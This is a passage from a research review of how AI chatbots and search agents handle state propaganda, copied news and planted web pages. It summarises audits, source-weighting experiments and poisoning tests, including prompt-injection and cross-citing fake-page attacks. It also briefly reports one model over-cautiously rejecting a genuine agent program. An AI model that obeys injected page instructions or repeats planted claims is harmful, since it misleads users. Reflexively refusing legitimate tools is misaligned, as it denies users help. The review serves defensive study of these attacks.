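Alyukov's figure would rise slightly, to about 7%, under the stricter rule used by Demos, which counted answers as harmful if they treated a fabricated claim as a legitimate part of a debate. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, four used them to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 included some kind of warning, but the rest presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The higher figure adds these ten or so answers to the 21 that confirmed a falsehood.

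Whether a citation with a warning is harmful depends on how the answer is used. A person who asks about a rumour is better off with an answer that names the source and says nobody has confirmed it. GDI accepts that citing even a sanctioned site is not a problem if the answer makes the source clear and puts the claim in context. But an agent that passes only the claim or the link to another program may lose the warning.

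Counting citations has the opposite weakness, because an answer can cite state media for something true. For example, a question about what the Russian government has announced may call for a Russian government source. The 34.6% in Latvia therefore measures exposure to state-linked sources, not the rate of false answers.

### Language, date and model

The language of the question made a large difference in Latvia, and other tests suggest a similar effect. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) found Russian state or state-linked media among the search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. It notes that a saved search result does not prove that the model used the page. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also asked questions in Russian about Sweden's 2026 election, and 20.9% of the answers cited hostile-state sources.

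One explanation is that a search in Russian returns Russian media. Another is that smaller languages have fewer reliable pages, leaving gaps for propaganda. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) mentions tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in languages such as Gaelic, Finnish and Norwegian. However, the Latvian answers had the lowest rate even though Latvian has far fewer speakers than English or Russian, perhaps because Latvian outlets cover their own election thoroughly.

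ISD found that the language of a query had only a limited effect. This doesn't directly contradict the Latvian study, because ISD compared a different set of languages and topics.

NewsGuard and Alyukov's team published and ran their tests within seven weeks of each other, so improvements in the models cannot explain why they disagreed. Over a longer period, the models may well have improved. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This result is more favourable than NewsGuard's in 2025, but the test used different falsehoods and prompts.

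Some of the recent audits used old or small models. OpenAI objected that GPT-4.1 mini, the model Demos tested, was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral said that Demos had used a raw model without the built-in reasoning and context checks of its ready-made agent. These are fair objections to applying the results to consumer chatbots, but they apply less to browsing agents, which many developers build on the same raw models.

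No company did best on everything, so a ranking of models depends on which measure is used. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions.

### The case for grooming

The argument for grooming starts from the fact that the network's operators publish millions of copies on sites that people can hardly use, and that chatbots sometimes cite them. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Grok listed one Pravda article among its sources on a Baltic topic and Claude listed two. Propagandists have also talked about the aim openly. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

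Demos's evidence of intent is weaker. Its researchers found 437 different links to the fake human rights group's content across a network of sites that reinforced one another, a technique they call "synthetic laundering". They also found that 98% of the pages they audited gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, and took this as a sign that the operators were targeting AI. But according to flyingpenguin, a standard WordPress plugin adds that setting automatically, and Demos's own site has it too. The setting would be evidence of intent only if it were much less common on ordinary sites.

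A better argument is that propagandists can create the data voids they exploit. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Before then, Sadeghi writes, the name was associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Because the pilot did not exist, the first pages that matched a search for him were false, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Any sufficiently detailed invention has this advantage until someone debunks it, and the invented ferry refund number works the same way.

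### The case for data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that a shortage of reliable pages explains the citations better than a successful campaign does. In their test, all 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the ten prompts about narrow or obscure claims. The three prompts about well-known falsehoods produced none in 96 answers. If the network had changed how models answer questions about the war in general, its influence should have appeared on the well-known topics too. Nearly all the citations also came from one chatbot, Copilot. That suggests a difference in how Copilot searches, since large amounts of Pravda text in the training data could have affected all four chatbots.

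Other results fit this account. Greene and Shapiro found the lowest rates on ordinary questions about Ukraine. Even NewsGuard found that chatbots handled heavily reported events well. When it asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces.

The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and most chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so they are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be. Three well-known falsehoods are also too few to represent the rest. The argument also depends on what grooming means. If it means changing a model through its training data, citations are a poor test, because a cited page normally comes from a live search. If it includes getting pages into search results, a groomer would succeed first on obscure topics, where there is little competition, so citations would be concentrated in data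 voids under both theories.

Sadeghi accepts both explanations, holding that some false claims reach chatbots because they fill a gap and others because someone published them so that chatbots would repeat them. They are compatible, since one concerns why a page ranks and the other why someone published it.

The Latvian study fits neither theory well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, the opposite of what data voids would produce. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. Citations of hostile sources also did not increase before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each language. A steady year-round campaign would not have produced an increase either, but the small share of Pravda links makes covert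 flooding an unlikely cause.

Access may be part of the reason. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media are free to read. A topic can therefore be well covered on the web but still be close to a data void for an agent that cannot open the good pages.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

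Counting more answers will not settle the dispute, but experiments like these could.

| Test | Result that favours grooming | Result that favours data voids |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search and ask about a claim that only the network's sites carry | The model repeats the claim, so it learned it in training | The model does not know the claim |
| Compare equally obscure claims that have one copy and fifty copies | More copies lead to more repetition | One copy is as effective as fifty |
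| Publish reliable pages about a claim and leave the network's pages online | Repetition continues | Repetition stops |

The first test would answer flyingpenguin's objection that Demos never checked whether the models had learned the claims in training. Evidence about training is limited so far. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reports that it got one of Meta's models to reproduce an RT article almost word for word but could not do the same with a site from another Russian campaign.

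None of these audits varied the number of copies, although volume is what distinguishes the Pravda network from other unreliable sites. Most of the network's 3.6 million articles are wasted effort if one page is enough to fill a data void, but the volume itself is dangerous if search engines or models treat a repeated claim as better supported.

Removing the network's pages from an agent's search results would show whether the agent depends on them. NewsGuard saw a similar case in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable sources. Sadeghi concludes that the claims had already saturated the web, but the result is equally consistent with other sites filling a data void. GDI's trial of an exclusion list was too small to show whether the answers became more accurate. Under either explanation, the network may add little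 that an agent could not find elsewhere, because its sites mostly republish Russian state media.

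## Controlled tests of how models weigh copies and source names

Controlled tests can vary the number of copies, which the audits of live tools did not do. Researchers write the reports themselves, put them in the model's prompt and change one thing at a time, such as the number of reports or the name of the publisher. These prompts are much simpler than a page of search results.

Psychologists studied the same questions in people long before language models. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that Americans were more likely to believe the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) recount this study in *Whose Facts Win?*, as well as later work on the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after a single repetition. Repetition can even outweigh the source's credibility.

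Early research on how language models weigh evidence focused on its content. In 2024, Wan and colleagues examined how a passage's relevance and style affect its influence on a model's answer, but did not test the effect of who wrote it. Two other teams reported that year that models tend to follow the majority of the passages in their prompts. Neither team separated a majority of independent passages from repeated copies of the same text, which is the important distinction for scraper sites.

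### Copies of a one-sentence report

Metales and colleagues, who counted copied articles in the news, also tested whether four models treat copies as confirmation. Two were small models run locally, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), and two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told each model to act as a careful fact-checker and answer True or False. In each prompt, they listed one or more reports, such as "[Metro Tribune] Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", and then asked whether the claim was true.

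Both the person and the newspaper are invented, so the models could not know the answer from training. True and false claims about Ta Tasken read the same, and the models accepted both at nearly the same rates. The experiment therefore measures how much evidence a model needs before it accepts a claim, not how well it detects false ones.

The table gives the share of 80 lies about invented people that each model accepted.

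| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Five identical, from five outlets | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
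| Three identical, from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three with different wording | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three identical, with a note that they share one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Ten identical, with the same note | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Three identical, with a table of original sources | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Three with different wording, and a note that they are rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

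Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the lies. When shown three copies of a report instead of one, Llama 3.2 changed its answer from False to True for 52 of the 80 lies, and phi4 did so for 55. Neither model changed any answer from True to False. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the lies after a single report, so its acceptance rate could not rise much.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 was not statistically significant, since 22 answers changed to True and 12 changed to False. However, the forced choice between True and False hid most of the effect of copies on this model. When the researchers added Unsure as a third answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered True for 11% of the lies after one report and 59% after three copies.

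Some of this effect may be reasonable. Three reporters who separately learned where Ta Tasken was born could easily write the same short sentence, so identical wording is weak evidence of copying here. Identical paragraphs in two full articles would be much stronger evidence, but the models saw only single sentences. The prompts that state where the reports came from are a fairer test of whether a model counts copies as separate sources.

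Adding copies did not steadily increase acceptance of lies. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three, though still more than with one. Prompt length does not explain phi4's drop, because phi4 accepted 93% of the lies when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Part of the drop occurred because some of phi4's answers reached the length limit before giving a verdict. Excluding those answers raises its acceptance rate with ten copies from 50% to 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop. A simple model in which every miscounted copy multiplies the odds therefore illustrates the danger but does not match how these models behaved.

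### Outlet names and wording

Llama 3.2 was more likely to accept a lie when the copies came from different outlets, as they do in a scraper network. It accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet and 71% when they came from three. Phi4's acceptance rate also depended on the number of outlets, but three copies from a single outlet were enough to raise it from 21% to 62%.

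Rewording affected the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, accepted 76% of lies when the copies were identical and every lie when three outlets worded it differently, a significant increase. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate fell from 71% to 34% with rewording. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when nothing in the prompt conflicts, models favour several paraphrases of one piece of evidence over independent pieces. A scraper that rewords its copies to escape a text detector may therefore also make them more persuasive to some models.

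Attributing three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets lowered acceptance for phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may itself look suspicious. When the reports were worded differently, the famous names made no difference.

### A note that the reports share one source

One set of prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A model that counted sources correctly would accept a claim about as often as it does after a single report. None of the four models did so consistently. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted 74% and 82% of the lies despite the note, far above their single-report rates of 6% and 21%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest with three copies (79% against 93%), but with ten copies and the same note its acceptance fell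 to 20%, though there was still only one source.

With the note attached to three copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered False for 90% of the lies and gave no verdict on the rest. It also rejected every true claim about the invented people. Counting the copies as one source can't explain this, because the same model accepted 64% of lies after a single report without a note. It evidently treated the note as a warning about the claim.

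A false note describing three copies as independent did not significantly raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance. But a note describing three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story lowered acceptance from 100% to 36%. A table listing the same wire-story number beside each outlet, with no instruction, had almost the same effect as the note about rewrites.

This caution protects an agent from planted lies, but it could also make the agent discard true news. Most of the copied articles the same researchers found in real newspapers were licensed reprints or material shared within media groups, and an accurate label on such a story would be enough to make the agent reject it. A wrong label would be worse, because someone who wanted to suppress a true story could publish a notice that all the reports of it come from one agency.

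Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour looks much more sensible when it can answer Unsure. With that option and the note, it answered Unsure for every claim. Without a note, it had answered Unsure for 89% of the lies after a single report, a similar result. A single unsupported sentence about a stranger's birthplace leaves room for doubt, and most of the harm comes from a prompt that makes the model answer False when it is in doubt. A developer who uses a model to filter claims should at least let it withhold judgement.

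### When the model already knows the answer

Copies did less to make models accept claims that contradicted what they had learned in training. Metales and colleagues tested 80 lies about known facts and 80 legitimate updates to such facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of the lies when shown no report, 16% when shown three copies of a report and 31% when shown three different wordings. For the true updates, the rates were 6%, 11% and 41%. The model's knowledge made it about as resistant to real changes as to lies. This is a problem if a model has learned the figure of 4,000 ferry passengers and then reads the correction to 1,400.

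The protection is also weaker than a model's apparent certainty suggests. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context to the prompts cut accuracy to 33.8%. In a later test, the prompts included wrong answers from other agents. As the number of those agents increased, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on facts whose surrounding subject the model had also learned well, and from 76% to 60% on facts it had learned in isolation. Facts about local news and small companies probably belong to the second group, if the model has learned them at all.

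### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues tested what 13 open models do when two named sources disagree. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, company, building or other subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers presented each of the 7,440 conflicts in both orders because many models favour whichever answer comes first.

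The sources were fictional too. They included government agencies ("Civil Registry of" an invented place), newspapers with familiar kinds of title such as "Herald", private individuals, and social media accounts made of random words and digits. The researchers measured the effect of naming the sources by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the names:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources).

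Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 0.55 when neither table names a source. If the probability rises to 0.80 when table A names a civil registry and table B names a social media user, the preference for the registry is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Subtracting 0.55 removes any tendency to pick version A for other reasons.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government and newspaper sources to people and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Among sources of the same type, models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

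The models' ranking of sources rests entirely on names, though most people would find it sensible. The models gave extra weight to invented newspapers because their titles sounded like those of real ones. Fake local papers that republish RT get the same advantage, and so would a scraper with a suitable title. An official name does not guarantee truth either, as with the Russian defence ministry's claim to have captured a Ukrainian village. Schuster and colleagues describe the models' preferences without treating them as correct, and note that no ranking of sources suits every context.

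When models could choose "Can't be answered", most gave that option a low probability, even when the prompt contained only two contradictory tables with no sources. The probability was 0.2% for two of the OLMo 2 models and 59% for the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the highest of the 13. In 11 models, the ranking of sources stayed the same when this option was added.

### Repetition against a better source

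The researchers then tested the strongest type of source against the weakest. A government agency supported one version, and social media users supported the other in three arrangements.

| Support for the social media version | Does the prompt name a second source? | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, under two users' names | Yes | 33.9 points |
| One table, under both users' names | Yes | 6.2 points |
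| The same table twice, under one user's name | No | 30.0 points |

Repeated text influenced the models far more than an extra source did. All the models switched to the social media version whenever the table appeared twice, but they kept to the government's version when one table carried both names. A careful reader would treat the first and second arrangements alike because they contain the same evidence, and the third adds none.

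This is the clearest evidence that repetition can overturn a model's preference for a better source. It seems to conflict with the judge experiment, in which Llama 3.2 accepted no lies after three copies from a single outlet, because Schuster and colleagues found that a version of the same model preferred repeated text. But the two tests differ in several ways. Schuster and colleagues had the model choose between two versions and recorded small changes in probability. In the judge experiment, the model gave a verdict on a single claim, so the experiment would have missed any shift too small to change that verdict from False to True. One test also used tables and the other used sentences. Nobody can yet give a general rule for how much each copy increases a model's belief in a claim.

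The setting is artificial in ways that probably matter. The models had to choose without step-by-step reasoning, both versions were equally plausible, and a program could easily have removed the duplicate tables. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced its effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. The same paper proposes a training method as a remedy.

### Do models move further for reliable websites?

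Tests with invented outlets cannot measure how well a model's trust in a source matches the source's reliability, because invented outlets have no actual reliability to compare against. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) instead used 132 real news websites, each with a reliability score that combines several published ratings. The study covered about 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5.

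Each trial had four steps:

1. The researchers asked a question with a numerical answer, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Angola in 1984.
2. They recorded the model's first answer.
3. They told the model that a named website gave a certain answer, and asked what it thought now. The website's supposed answer was either the truth or the truth multiplied by a third, a half, two or three.
4. They measured how far the model's answer moved.

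If the model first answers 40 and then changes to 55, it has moved by 15. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of these moves and the reliability of the websites. It is 1 if the model always moves more for more reliable sites, and 0 if move size and reliability are unrelated.

The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. A second measure compared trials with the same question and the same false figure but different websites. The model changed its answer more for the more reliable site in 51–52% of the comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Ties count as half a win, and they are common because the models kept their first answer in almost half of all trials. Ties alone cannot explain why the scores are so close to 50%, because if half the comparisons were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the reliable site won only 54% of the rest.

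Popularity had a slightly larger effect than reliability (overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03), but both effects are too small to say that these models follow popular websites. Larger and newer models were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones, although they improved in other ways. When a website contradicted a correct first answer, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may therefore reject more false figures, but apparently because they know more about the subject, not because they make better use of the website's name.

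That helps little when an agent is in a data void and has no knowledge of its own to rely on. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models used outside claims best on the question sets where their first answers were most accurate.

To find the cause of the low scores, the researchers also asked the models to rate each website before updating. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some information about the sites. The models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.09 with the published scores. The models therefore rated the sites imperfectly and then made incomplete use of their ratings. Schuster and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they compared the source that a model called more credible with the source it followed in a conflict. The two significantly contradicted each other in 38 of 195 cases.

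Source discernment is a limited measure of calibration because it depends only on how the moves rank by size. A model that moved much too far for every website, but slightly further for the reliable ones, could still score 1. Most of the claims are also false by design, whichever website they are attributed to, and a figure three times too high should not persuade a well-informed model, even from an excellent newspaper.

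### Named websites and described sources

Other experiments have found that models do respond to credibility. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the same false claim influenced models more when it came from an apparently more credible source, such as an expert or an authoritative reference. Results may differ between experiments because some prompts reveal more about a source's credibility. A phrase such as "authoritative reference" explicitly describes the source as trustworthy, and "Civil Registry" strongly implies that it is. A website's name helps only if the model remembers the site's reputation and applies it. Scraper sites give an agent only a name, often one too obscure to have a reputation.

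The sycophancy study also found that models were particularly influenced by a claim presented as the official result of a lookup tool. An agent receives its search results from a tool, so it could give a scraper's page more weight than a user's statement with the same content. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that presenting a claim as a search result did not make two smaller GPT models more selective about websites.

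All these prompts consist mainly of bare claims, but real pages contain much more. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four sources competed to influence a model's answer, so an equal share of influence was 25%. Across six reasoning models, a source that made only a bare claim had 25% or less. A scraper's page usually contains a reporter's full account, with names, figures and quotations. Tests with one-sentence reports cannot measure how much that detail adds to a false claim's influence.

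### Stronger models that know where reports came from

The models in the three main experiments are weaker than the best models of late 2026. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested newer models on 2,976 probability puzzles with exact answers. In each puzzle, two sources each issued three reports about a claim, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt explained how the reports arose and how strongly errors were correlated within each source. The model had to state the probability that the claim was true.

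Three agreeing reports from one source count as 1.70 independent reports if their correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if they are exact copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the first two values to within 0.01. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three exact copies a weight of about 2.9, almost as if they were independent. At that weight, the copies would raise a 50% probability to about 86%, when the correct figure is 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight.

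The strongest models can therefore do the arithmetic when someone supplies the numbers. Model size may not be the only reason for the difference between models, since Opus and Sol used a small amount of reasoning before they answered, while Haiku and Luna used none. Haiku's result remains relevant because developers often choose cheaper models with little or no reasoning for routine web reading.

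*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave models descriptions of the evidence instead of probabilities, and measured how often a change in the reports changed a model's choice between two conflicting versions. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating one report changed the choice by 2 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who relayed the same report changed it by 5.7. Giving the second speaker a separate observation instead changed it by 58.7 points. This is close to how a model should weigh copies and independent evidence, and very different from the repetition effect in the older models. The separate observation also changed GPT-5.4's choice by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. However, in another part of the study, where the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence also varied, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point.

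Zhang and colleagues also tested how a source's track record affects a model's choice. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the competing source in 4 of 8, and the researchers then swapped the two records. A model that always followed the better record would change its choice every time, giving an effect of 100 points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
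|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but Qwen3.8-27B ignored that judgment when choosing, while GPT-6 Sol always acted on it. Asking an agent which sources are reliable therefore doesn't establish that it is well calibrated. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where several papers often report one clinical trial. Models that recognised the shared trial could still give the papers too much combined weight.

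Even GPT-6 Sol's perfect score depends on a prompt that lists each source's past successes. A scraper's page has no such list, and its owner has usually removed the credit line that would show that the copies share an origin. An agent on the web would have to find this information itself and choose which pages to open.

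## Controlled tests with planted pages

Researchers test browsing agents by adding a page they have prepared to real or realistic search results. Unlike prompts with ready-made reports, this setup lets the agent choose its own searches and look again if it doubts a page. Only the agent under test receives the planted page, so the page cannot mislead the public.

### Content farms in ordinary results

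In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) began by estimating how often ordinary searches return content farms, sites that publish shallow articles stuffed with keywords to rank higher. A language model wrote 1,000 queries that different kinds of people might type, and the researchers collected up to ten Google results for each. GPT-4.1 flagged 380 of the 8,933 sites collected (4.3%) as probable content farms.

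If these sites were scattered at random, about a third of the result lists would contain at least one. They probably cluster on certain subjects, which would lower that share. The labels also come from only one model and could be wrong, and a shallow article can be accurate, so 4.3% is not the rate of false pages.

### SafeSearch

The main experiment, which began in September 2025, used 300 innocent questions, such as which antivirus program protects best against ransomware. They cover five kinds of risk, with 60 questions each:

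- **advertising**, where the agent recommends a product regardless of its quality;
- **bias**, where it repeats a stereotype;
- **harmful output**, such as dangerous household advice;
- **prompt injection**, where it obeys an instruction in the page;
- **misinformation**, where it repeats a false or unsupported claim.

The agent received the text of five real Google results, followed by one planted page that GPT-4.1-mini had written. If the agent searched again, the new results contained no planted page. GPT-4.1-mini also used a checklist to judge whether each answer showed the intended fault, even when it was the model being tested. Two people who marked 200 answers agreed with its verdicts on 96% and 98% of them.

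The researchers built three types of agent. The simplest passes the user's exact question to Google and answers from the results. A tool-calling agent chooses its own search queries and can search up to three times. A deep research agent splits the question into parts and searches in several rounds before writing. The table shows how often the planted page succeeded.

| Model | One search | Tool calling | Deep research |
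|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rate of any tool-calling agent, at 4.6%. Without the planted page, agents failed in only 0.8% of answers on average, so the page caused nearly all the failures.

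The rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the test cases. They kept a case only if Qwen3-8B failed with the planted page and passed without it, and they discarded 69–93% of draft cases, depending on the kind of risk. An average bad page would probably cause failures less often.

Misinformation pages succeeded most often, and prompt injection pages generally least often. With the deep research design, GPT-4.1-mini repeated the misinformation in 77% of cases but obeyed the injected instruction in only 9%. An instruction looks out of place in an article in a way that a false figure does not. An agent that reads scraped news may therefore be more likely to repeat an accidental false figure, such as "12%", than to obey a hidden command.

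Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the agent's prompt helped little. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen each page before the agent read it caught only 44% of the planted pages but cut their success rate by roughly half. The same model had relied on many such pages when it was the agent, so it could detect some bad pages but did not consistently do so while answering a question.

### Counting endorsements

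In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) also planted pages in search results. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted an attack as successful only if the final answer endorsed the attacker's claim, usually by recommending an invented brand. In 572 runs without planted pages, no model recommended the attacker's choice.

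In their threat model, the attacker can publish pages but cannot change the search engine's ranking method, control a government site or see the agent's instructions. The model also assumes that any query close to the user's question returns at least one planted page, and that queries on other matters return only real results.

| Type of manipulation | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
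| Instruction hidden in the page's code | 0.3% |
| False claim hidden in the page's code | 2.4% |
| False claim only in the search snippet | 1.2% |
| One page that appears authoritative | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

Overall, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini, 21.2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. A failed attack could still influence the answer. When three pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not endorse the claim still moved clearly towards it.

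Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three when the pages appeared independent, but stayed roughly flat when they were copies of one authoritative-looking page. Moving three planted pages up or down the list made no significant difference.

This result for exact copies is better than what Schuster and colleagues found when they repeated a table in the prompts of older models. It is less reassuring about reworded copies, because a program could turn one false article into a review, a news item and a forum post, which would look much like the three apparently independent pages. This part of the test covered only one model, so others may react differently to repetition.

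A low success rate can also come from too much suspicion. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models about skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and planted three pages recommending a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.5 accepted the invented skill in 16 of 18 cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 17, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in none. But in ten cases with only real results, Claude never gave a useful answer, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent program, or its skills. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.4-mini was well calibrated on this subject, and GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% on the main questions did not predict its behavior here.

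### False conclusions in long reports

Deep research agents may run many searches and take notes before they write a report, which gives them more chances to notice an error. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these agents do notice errors. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a model write documents that supported it. One false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a feature that does not exist.

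The researchers ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. They counted a report as a failure only if it adopted the false conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. The failure rate was 0% with no planted documents and 54.7% on average with one. Additional documents made little difference, with rates of 59.5% for two, 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five.

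Presentation had a larger effect. Documents written like research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 53.0% for blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the papers to obscure institutions instead of prestigious ones lowered the success rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. A scraper site that republishes a paper or a professional news story keeps much of its persuasive presentation.

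The models could identify these documents as misleading when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including the three that later ran the research agents, all judged it false. The failure therefore comes partly from the research process, in which the agent turns a page into a note and later uses the note without rechecking the page.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers could not alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as files. An agent may reasonably trust a user's files more than search results, so these rates may not apply to web pages.

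### Newer models

More capable models have not eliminated the problem. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on shopping questions, using a collection of 72,039 real pages plus one of three sets of 770 planted pages that promoted invented brands. The first set stated the false claim directly, the second worked it into ordinary guides or reviews, and the third surrounded it with apparent evidence such as ratings and certificates. The table counts only runs in which the agent encountered an invented brand. Figures in brackets are for a prompt that urged caution.

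| Model | Direct claim | Ordinary guide or review | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% (17.2%) | 38.6% (19.6%) | 51.6% (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (33.3%) | 47.6% (49.2%) | 46.8% (42.9%) |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% (10.9%) | 32.3% (24.2%) | 35.9% (18.8%) |

These rates are much higher than the 0% that Chen and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two tests used different questions and pages, and Bi and colleagues also counted weak recommendations, such as calling a brand "worth considering". The cautious prompt helped Claude and Kimi considerably but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

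In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) edited search results to replace the correct answer to a factual question with a plausible wrong one. Across 14 models, the wrong answer appeared in the final response 68% of the time. The rate was about half for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6. Those four also gave the wrong answer to 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

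Even accurate pages can mislead agents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate pages that answered a slightly different question, and agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. An old but accurate report that a different ferry company overcharged might confuse an agent in the same way.

### Does searching further correct the error?

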